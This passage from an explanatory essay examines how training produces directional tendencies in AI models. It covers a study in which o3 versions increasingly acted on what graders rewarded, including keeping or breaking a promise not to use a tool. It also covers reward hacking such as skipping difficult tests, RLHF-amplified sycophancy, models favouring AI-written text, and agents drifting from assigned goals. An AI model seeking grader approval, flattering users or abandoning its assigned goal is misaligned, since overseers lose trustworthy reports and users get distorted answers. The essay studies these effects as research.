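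Turner imagines a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". None of these computations has to involve reward. If the robot always worked in a room with blue walls, reward and blue walls would both accompany success, and Turner sees no reason to expect it to become more interested in one than the other. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants without making that their main aim.

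The essay counts a system as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Turner accepts that such systems are possible, and limits the argument to methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Critics think even this limited argument is too strong. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. Some of these methods search explicitly for the actions with the highest expected score. A simple training method could also produce a model that does such a search internally.

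Language models raise a further difficulty. They are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any computation that already refers to reward. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, shows that this can happen. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run before any safety training. They then trained the copies on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user, preferred ordinary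 loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies wrote compact loops, so if the first did so 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points.

The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the corresponding gap stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task, and whether it kept the promise depended heavily on which behaviour the documents said graders rewarded.

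This is strong evidence that some trained models represent what a grader rewards and act on it. It doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, since a model could seek approval as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developers didn't intend. For example, a model might have a fixed habit of skipping difficult software tests without reasoning about who is grading it. The finding also extends beyond o3's generation. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although awareness alone is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour.

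A model may have a representation related to reward before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in an artificial maze. Punishment in the maze activated a pattern, already present in the base model, that tracked how badly things were going relative to the model's goals. When the researchers added this pattern during unrelated tasks, words for failure became more likely. By the definition used here, this pattern would be a represented objective only if the model also used it to choose actions that improve its situation.

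Models that work very differently inside can all earn high reward in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of model that could score equally well: one that seeks reward, one that behaves well to gain influence later, and one with a patchwork of habits, each suited to some of the tasks. The patchwork may be enough when developers use only a few kinds of test. New kinds of task favour a model with a general aim, because it can work out what the grader would reward even when it has no suitable habit. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently once people start using them.

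### From a small reward gap to a large bias

The patchwork of habits is the interesting case for directional tendencies, and a simple version of it can be calculated exactly. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the new model close to the starting one. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new model's, training tries to maximise the average, over the new model's answers, of

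r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where r is the reward and β determines the size of the penalty.

Suppose a user says something false and the model can either agree or correct the mistake. It agrees with probability p, and agreeing earns Δ more reward than correcting. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + Δ/β

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of agreeing. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(Δ/β). With any number of possible answers, the best new model is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

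If Δ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of e², or 7.4. A model that agreed half the time will now agree 88% of the time. The result depends heavily on β and on where the model started:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement from 10% to | Agreement from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 15% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% | 99% |

A gap of 0.1 is small. Developers commonly estimate rewards by having human raters compare pairs of answers, on a scale where a gap of Δ means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ). For a gap of 0.1 this is 52.5%, so raters who only slightly prefer the agreeable answer can produce a model that gives it 88% of the time. A weak penalty makes the small bias obvious here, as thousands of steps did for the slightly biased counter.

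The calculation does not require a stored aim of pleasing the user, but it does not rule one out, because a model with that aim could have the same probabilities.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They show that the change in the frequency of any behaviour equals its covariance with exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β). (The β here is the reciprocal of theirs.) This is Price's equation for selection, with exp(r/β) as fitness and no transmission term. The result is relevant to a dispute in the comments on *Optimisation*, an essay that contrasts behaviour guided by predictions with behaviour that some process has selected. One commenter objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, isn't selection because it has no pool of competing candidates. Another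 replied that both processes make local changes with little or no foresight. Whichever description of gradient descent is better, the ideal result of this kind of training satisfies Price's equation.

The covariance also explains how training can make a model more agreeable even when agreeable answers score lower on average. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 0.5, while 99% of agreeable answers earn 0.4 and the other 1% earn 1.0. With a β of 1, training reduces agreement from 50% to about 48%. With a β of 0.05, the rare high-scoring answers dominate and agreement rises above 99%. The average reward gap predicts the direction of the change only when training changes the model slightly.

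### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's view against the facts or sound judgment. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models, the programs that estimate what raters will like, encourage this. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

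That figure describes reward models, not how often deployed assistants flatter people. On most of the prompts, the reward favoured correction. The researchers had a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

Choosing among candidates leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this rise in sycophancy can't come from a new aim inside the model, and the scorer's small preference is enough to explain it. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, as the calculation would suggest. A goal is therefore not needed to explain sycophancy in general, though it might still explain flattery that adapts to each user.

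The preference in the reward has at least two possible sources. Raters may like an answer that feels supportive even when they know it is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important source, models should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers.

They also calculate the smallest correction that would prevent training from increasing sycophancy. It is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, and in the two-answer example it equals exactly 0.1. To apply it, developers would need to detect such agreement reliably, which is difficult because a model can endorse a view indirectly, for instance by choosing which facts to mention. Training against a flawed detector might teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

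### A preference for AI-written text

Language models also tend to choose items described by a language model over items described by a person. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models wrote their own versions, then chose between a human and an AI description of each item, with every pair shown in both orders. To check whether the AI versions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose without telling them which descriptions were written by AI.

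| Item | Author of the AI version | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products but disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. The human figures, which Laurito and colleagues call preliminary, come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item.

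One possible explanation is that each model favours its own writing. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalysing the results. Żatuchin declares a competing interest, running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public. The AI version of a product won 78.8% of the time when the same model wrote and chose it, and 77.5% when the writer and chooser were different models. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models largely shared a preference for AI-written text, and any additional preference for their own was far smaller.

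This fits an explanation based on familiarity. Żatuchin cites evidence that AI judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar data would then find similar text predictable. Training for approval could have a similar effect, because it may favour writing that most people find convincing, as *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) suggests. Neither explanation requires a goal of helping other AI systems. But familiarity can't explain everything. In another study Żatuchin cites, simply labelling a text as the model's own changed the score the model gave it, and several studies have found that models favour text from their own developer's family of models.

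The five models in these experiments are now old, but researchers have since found a tendency in the same direction. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts who compared literature reviews ranked the human drafts first. An AI judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the usual Elo scale, which is used in chess, a player that far behind would almost never win. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an AI judge with no information about who wrote the stories gave every AI-written one a perfect score for originality and several other qualities, while human judges disagreed.

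Laurito and colleagues expect practical consequences if models start making purchases or screening applications. To compete, people might have to pay for an AI system to rewrite their work, a cost the researchers call a "gate tax". If AI agents became traders, human traders might slowly lose business to them. Both could happen without the models aiming to exclude people.

### Do models' choices reveal a utility function?

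Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that many such preferences belong to a single system of values. They described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For each model, they fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average μ and a random variation σ. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

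Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If x's average is one unit higher and both values of σ are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

If a model chose between every pair of outcomes by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also had firmer preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including some that place AI systems above people. They retrained one model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and its political bias also fell in scenarios outside the training data.

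The low number of cycles rules out haphazard answers, but choosing by any fixed score for each outcome would prevent cycles, whatever the score measures. A program that always chose the longer description would have none, because A can't be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. A more plausible score for a language model is how favourably people write about each outcome, which it could learn from prediction alone. Whether these utilities are goals depends on whether they also guide what the model does when nobody asks it to choose between two outcomes.

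It can also be hard to tell what produced a forced choice. Żatuchin checked the records of the AI–AI bias experiments where this was possible and found that the order of the two texts decided a median of 40% of items. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this problem by averaging over both orders. If a model always answers "A", averaging keeps that habit from creating a false preference, but makes the habit look like a considered judgment that the outcomes are equal.

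Models were less consistent in other tests. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared what models said about relying on people or algorithms with what they chose when they had to rely on one. The two did not match, and they still did not match when the researchers repeated the experiments in January 2026 with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single stable utility function should not give different rankings depending on how someone asks. But people's words and choices often conflict too, and few would conclude that people have no values.

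*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors a model makes over repeated attempts at a task into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 11 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is 12, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is 1, which is a fifth of the total error of 5. Hägele and colleagues call this fraction "error-incoherence". In all the tasks and frontier models they measured, it rose as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments.

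This counts against the idea that long failures mostly come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal. It doesn't conflict directly with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, whose models gave one-letter answers instead of carrying out a long series of actions. It also doesn't show that directional tendencies disappear. If the answers in the example became 10 and 14, variance would make up half the error, but the average would still be 12. Over thousands of uses, the variance would largely average out and the bias would remain.

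### Why a shared bias does not cancel

The same arithmetic applies when many people use one model. Suppose 100 people mark essays, and their biases for or against a certain style are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 marks. The group's average bias then has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1 mark. If all 100 people switch to a model that is biased by 3 marks, the group's average bias will be 3 marks. The group as a whole is then more biased than before, even though the model is less biased than a typical person in it.

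Human errors are never fully independent, because people share teachers, fashions and prejudices. If the correlation between any two markers' biases is ρ, the variance of the average for N markers is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With a σ of 10, an N of 100 and a ρ of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.3 marks, compared with 1 if ρ were 0, and adding more markers hardly reduces it. Using one model for everything is the extreme case, in which ρ is 1.

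Peer review by AI models may be an early example. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review papers with long appendices. On papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2020 to 2023. The figure was below 30% for GPT-5, an older model, so this tendency has grown as models have improved.

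The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because only 14% of the models' criticisms rested on the appendix alone. The humans and the models also reviewed different papers, and the researchers used AI models to identify which section each criticism referred to. A model would produce this pattern without a goal of finding fault with appendices if it examined every page and gave supporting details the same weight as the central argument.

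Criticisms in reviews posted by human reviewers now also involve the appendix more often. The share that did was between 6% and 11% every year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026, soon after the release of the newer models. Ghosh and colleagues infer that reviewers are taking criticisms from AI tools. If three reviewers of a paper do this, the author may receive the same minor complaint three times and mistake it for independent agreement.

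Using models from different companies reduces bias only if their biases differ. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how strongly models favour individualist over collectivist values. Claude and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.017 standard deviations. Gemini's bias was about a third of a standard deviation weaker but in the same direction, so averaging the three would have reduced the bias without removing it.

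## Feedback loops: drift in conversations, recommendations and retraining

A bias that barely shows in one answer can determine where a process ends up when each output becomes the next input. Suppose a program repeatedly rewrites a text, and every version is either neutral or positive in tone. Each round, it turns a neutral text positive with probability 0.10 and a positive text neutral with probability 0.02. After one round, about 90 out of 100 neutral texts are still neutral, so the bias would be hard to see in a single check.

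In the long run, as many texts turn positive in each round as turn neutral. If s is the positive share, then 0.10(1 − s) = 0.02s, so s is 0.10/0.12, or about 83%. Each round multiplies the distance from 83% by 1 − 0.10 − 0.02, or 0.88, so the distance halves in about five and a half rounds.

| Round | Positive share if all texts start neutral | Positive share if all texts start positive |
|---|---|---|
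| 1 | 10% | 98% |
| 5 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% |
| 20 | 77% | 85% |
| 50 | 83% | 83% |

The ratio of the two probabilities determines the final share, and their sum determines the speed. If both were ten times smaller, the share would still reach 83%, but halving the distance to that level would take about 57 rounds. Unlike the biased counter, this process recovers from disturbances. If someone replaced every text with a neutral one, the positive share would return to 83%, even though the program contains no target share and handles only one text at a time.

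### Learners who learn from learners

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) apply the same arithmetic to languages passed from one learner to the next. Each learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and speaks that language to the next learner. A learner's prior is the probability it gives each language before hearing anything. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as a measure of how much evidence the learner would need before adopting a language.

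Suppose each learner's prior gives language A a probability of 60% and language B 40%. Each learner hears one utterance, which fits the speaker's language 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner who hears an utterance that fits A gives A a probability of 0.54/0.58, or 93%. After an utterance that fits B, the probability of A is 0.06/0.42, or 14%. If learners choose a language at random with these probabilities, someone who learns from an A speaker ends up with B 14.8% of the time, and someone who learns from a B speaker ends up with A 22.2% of the time. In the long run, A's share is 22.2/(22.2 + 14.8), or 60%, the same as the prior.

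Clearer evidence slows this down without changing the result. If utterances fitted the speaker's language 99% of the time, the distance to 60% would take 16.5 generations to halve, instead of 1.5. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chain converges on the prior for any set of languages, as long as every language can eventually lead to every other. The first speaker's language enters the chain only once and its influence fades, while the prior acts on every generation without any learner trying to restore it.

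The proof requires learners to choose at random in this way. In this example, learners who always picked the most probable language would adopt whichever one they heard. Each language would then lose 10% of its learners per generation, and the chain would spend half its time in each, so the prior would have no effect. But if utterances fitted the speaker's language only 55% of the time, the prior would outweigh any single utterance and everyone would speak A. A language model can also produce either a random answer or its most likely one, so *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) looks for ways to tell which pattern a model follows.

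Kalish (2007) confirmed the prediction in an experiment where people learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains of learners arrived at rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started from. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same procedure to find out what language models assume by default.

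### Models talking to models

A conversation between two copies of the same model, known as self-play, is also a loop, since each reply becomes part of the other copy's input. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied whether such conversations settle into patterns that depend on the model. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, and told one participant to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Some debates were self-play and others paired different models.

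A separate program converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average to compare final replies across topics. The self-play debates started in the same region of the embedding space and moved apart, and each model's final replies tended towards their own region.

To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest rival. They divided this by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its final replies from their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they interpreted anything above 1 as separation. But this score can never fall below 1. For any two clouds of points, the average squared distance between them is the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance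 d² between their centres, so

score = 1 + (rival's spread + d²) / own spread

Two identical clouds would score 2. Ko and Geiping also publish the spreads, so readers can work out how much of each score comes from the distance between the centres.

| Model | Score | Part due to distance between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.31 | 1.07 |
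| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.55 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 0.31 |

Nearly half of Gemini's high score comes from the other model's larger spread. The models do differ, since with 20 topics chance alone would contribute only about 0.06 to Nemotron's score. But their regions overlap a great deal. On a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, the final replies scored 0.066 when grouped by model and −0.032 when grouped by topic.

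For five of the eight models, final replies on different topics were also more spread out than the first turns. An attractor should draw nearby starting points together, so the term fits these regions only loosely. The controls provide better evidence for attractors. The models still separated when both participants had neutral roles, and when Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar places. A different embedding program gave broadly similar results. However, nobody disturbed a conversation to see whether it would return to its earlier course, and an embedding records features of the text rather than whatever inside the model produced them.

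When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, but Grok and Gemini ended 1.3% farther apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint (0) to its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67, although it had only one partner.

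Part of this pull may be an artefact. Where a single debate ends depends partly on chance, and that chance effect would not carry over to a new debate, whoever the partner was. Because the partner's endpoint doesn't include the same chance effect, losing it looks like movement towards the partner. If two identical models had endpoints that differed only by chance, each would appear to move about halfway towards the other. The apparent direction of dominance also depends on the method used. It reversed in 7 of 17 pairings when Ko and Geiping averaged over topics before making the comparison.

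The text of the debates is stronger evidence of influence. An AI judge found that Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and that its partners did so more with Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. The debates also moved toward agreement on average, even though the participants had instructions to take opposite sides. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while the share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. The models' stated positions did not all change in the same way. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to become more neutral, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

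The best-known case of such drift comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card, which reports on pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The card describes a "consistent gravitation toward consciousness exploration, existential questioning, and spiritual/mystical themes" (quoted in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss*, 2025). Ko and Geiping put this at more than 90% of self-play conversations, which typically moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words.

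Ko and Geiping cite the writer Scott Alexander's explanation, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the one before, nobody would notice the change from one reply to the next, but after forty steps the replies would be seven times as effusive as at the start. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish, who both work at Anthropic, the interviewer also describes the behaviour as a feedback loop.

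Another possible explanation is that Opus 4 prefers these themes. The system card lists philosophical exploration of consciousness among the interactions in which Opus 4 expressed apparent happiness. A model with such a preference might return to the theme after its partner changed the subject, whereas amplification requires the partner to continue the theme. The loop also takes time to develop, but when Opus 4 could end its conversations with itself, it did so at turn 7 on average.

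Some loops alternate between states instead of settling into one. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row. The researchers measured the difference between two versions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. Each new paraphrase resembled the version from two steps earlier. This held for different models, prompts and lengths of text, and switching models or prompts partway through disrupted the cycle only slightly.

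The two-state loop behaves this way when both probabilities are high. If wording A becomes wording B with probability 0.95, and B becomes A with the same probability, each round multiplies the difference from the long-run average by 1 − 0.95 − 0.95, or −0.9. Because this factor is negative, the text swings back and forth between the two wordings. A request to paraphrase could easily create such a loop, because the model has to change the wording but usually produces one of only a few alternatives.

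### Recommenders and their users

A recommendation system also affects its own future inputs, because what it shows people influences who keeps using it and what they like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system can therefore become more accurate by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable.

A recommender can end up with a more predictable audience by accident. Suppose a news site has equal numbers of sports fans, whose clicks it predicts 90% of the time, and readers with broad tastes, whose clicks it predicts 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 75%. If 5% of the fans and 20% of the other readers leave each month, then after a year 89% of the remaining users are sports fans and accuracy is 87%. The software hasn't improved, and nothing in it favours driving people away.

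A system that selects content because that content shifts users is different, since it would choose other content if the shift stopped improving its score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learning method behaves as though the incentive weren't there. They built two tests to check which methods keep the incentive to shift users hidden.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so predicting zero for both would be best if its predictions didn't affect the numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero next time. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average penalty of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces the average penalty to about 1.25, all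 of it from the first number.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced this behavior, because it follows the slope of the current error, which always leads back to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower errors, so the procedure copied them, which is the kind of selection Price's equation describes. With this addition, large populations often failed the test, although no learner had anticipated the benefit.

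The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move and should maximize only its current reward.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that ignores the future should therefore defect every time, and ordinary methods did. Population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, often did too, without a population. In three of five runs, Q-learning cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

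Q-learning failed because the learner usually repeated its last move. It therefore mostly experienced defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0. This made cooperation seem about as good as defection or better, even though the learner gave future rewards no weight. A method can thus act on an incentive to influence the future without representing any future outcome.

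Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. They built some drift into the simulation by making users more interested in the topic of any article they were shown, and more or less loyal depending on what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Within a few hundred steps, the whole audience usually consisted of one type of user.

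The shift under ordinary training is accidental, and population-based training adds a further shift that exists because it improves the score. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely fixed the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well for the recommender. The simulated users are very crude, so these results are about learning methods and can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change people.

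Chatbots can form similar loops with their users. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that a chatbot's guesses about a user stay in the conversation and shape its next guesses. In Yao's example, a chatbot infers that an exhausted user's job matters most, so when the user keeps refusing to write a report, it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. Yao attributes this to a strategy of keeping the user engaged, but the pattern could also arise without one if, as with the news site, dissatisfied users leave and those who remain reinforce it.

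Yao offers no experiment, but describes a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which an ideally rational user updates correctly on everything a chatbot provides. Even that user could gradually come to believe something false. Careful reasoning may therefore not be enough to protect a user if what the chatbot mentions depends on what the user already believes.

### Retraining on model output

Text written by models can end up in the training data of later models, which creates a slower loop. Suppose 1% of texts mention a rare disease, and each new model learns from 100 texts written by the previous one. Even if every model copies the proportions in its data perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 texts mentions the disease. If none does, no later model in the chain can learn about it. Researchers call this gradual loss of information from the original data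 "model collapse".

The average share across many such chains stays at 1%, because mentions of the disease become more common in a few of them. The directional tendency is a decline in variety. The probability that two randomly chosen texts differ in whether they mention the disease falls by an average of 1% per generation, so it halves in 69 generations. Genetic drift follows the same arithmetic, and a chain that loses every mention of the disease can't regain one. With a million texts per generation, halving that probability would take about 690,000 generations, so in large training sets sampling alone puts only the rarest material at risk.

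If each new model instead learns from everything so far, including the original 100 human texts, each batch of model-written text is a smaller share of the total than the one before. The variety lost in the nth generation is then proportional to 1/n² rather than constant. Even over an unlimited number of generations, these losses add up to less than 1%.

A systematic bias is harder to contain. Suppose every model produces a certain kind of text 1 percentage point more often than its training data does. If each model learns only from its predecessor, the tenth will produce it 10 points too often. If all the earlier data are kept, the excess will be 2.9 points for the tenth model and 5.2 for the hundredth, and will keep rising slowly. Adding fresh human text works better, because the excess never goes above 2 points if that text makes up half of every training set.

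Iterated learning leads to the same general conclusion. In a closed chain, where each learner learns only from the one before, information about the world is lost and only the learners' biases remain. In experiments where what people said also depended on the things they were describing, the resulting languages reflected both the learners' biases and the structure of the world. Selection can also help. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* notes that chains of learners produce degenerate languages when nobody has to communicate with them, but structured and expressive ones when somebody does. Developers apply a similar pressure when they filter out useless model output before training, though they can only preserve what the filter recognises.

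### Losing an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from a goal that someone assigned to it. Unlike the other tendencies in this section, it can be measured only if the agent has an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) assigned it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the opposite goal but contained no order to change.

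The drift score compares these runs with runs that had no pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. After 30 steps, agents with a simple instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with a simple instruction to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly in every case. Because the agents drifted in both directions, a fixed preference for one of the goals can't explain all of the drift.

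In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits for up to 64 steps as a means to its real goal of lower emissions, and then switch back to pursuing that goal directly. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, but in the most difficult condition it failed to sell many of the shares it already held, which gave it a score of 0.72. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

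To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's history with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they deleted the history but kept the shares, drift stopped increasing with the length of the first phase. But when they kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of those replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

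If this explanation is correct, goal drift can be a feedback loop like the others. Every action enters the agent's history and serves as an example for the next. The agent could lose its assigned goal this way without acquiring a new one.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under 30 steps of pressure, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the takeover followed a 32-step phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within ten steps.

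Some of this apparent drift may come from misunderstanding the task. After the takeover, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. GPT-5 mini made this mistake much less when the system prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held, so it had probably misunderstood the task. The first takeover experiment also relied on a single GPT-4o mini transcript. In a second setting, where agents ranked patients in a hospital's emergency queue, most models recovered fully after taking over.

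Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would follow a new goal when the history of their earlier actions stayed the same. A model maximised profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Before the prompt changed, the models that carried on would have seemed the most committed to their goal.

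## What goal-directedness evaluations measure and what they miss

Several groups have tried to calculate how strongly a system pursues a goal, instead of judging by how committed it seems. Some scores measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, and others measure how much of its ability a model applies to a goal. A steady tendency can get a high score, a low one or none, depending on what the tester chooses to measure.

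### How MEG works

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical score based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is high when assuming that a system is optimising a particular utility function predicts its choices much better than chance does. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time.

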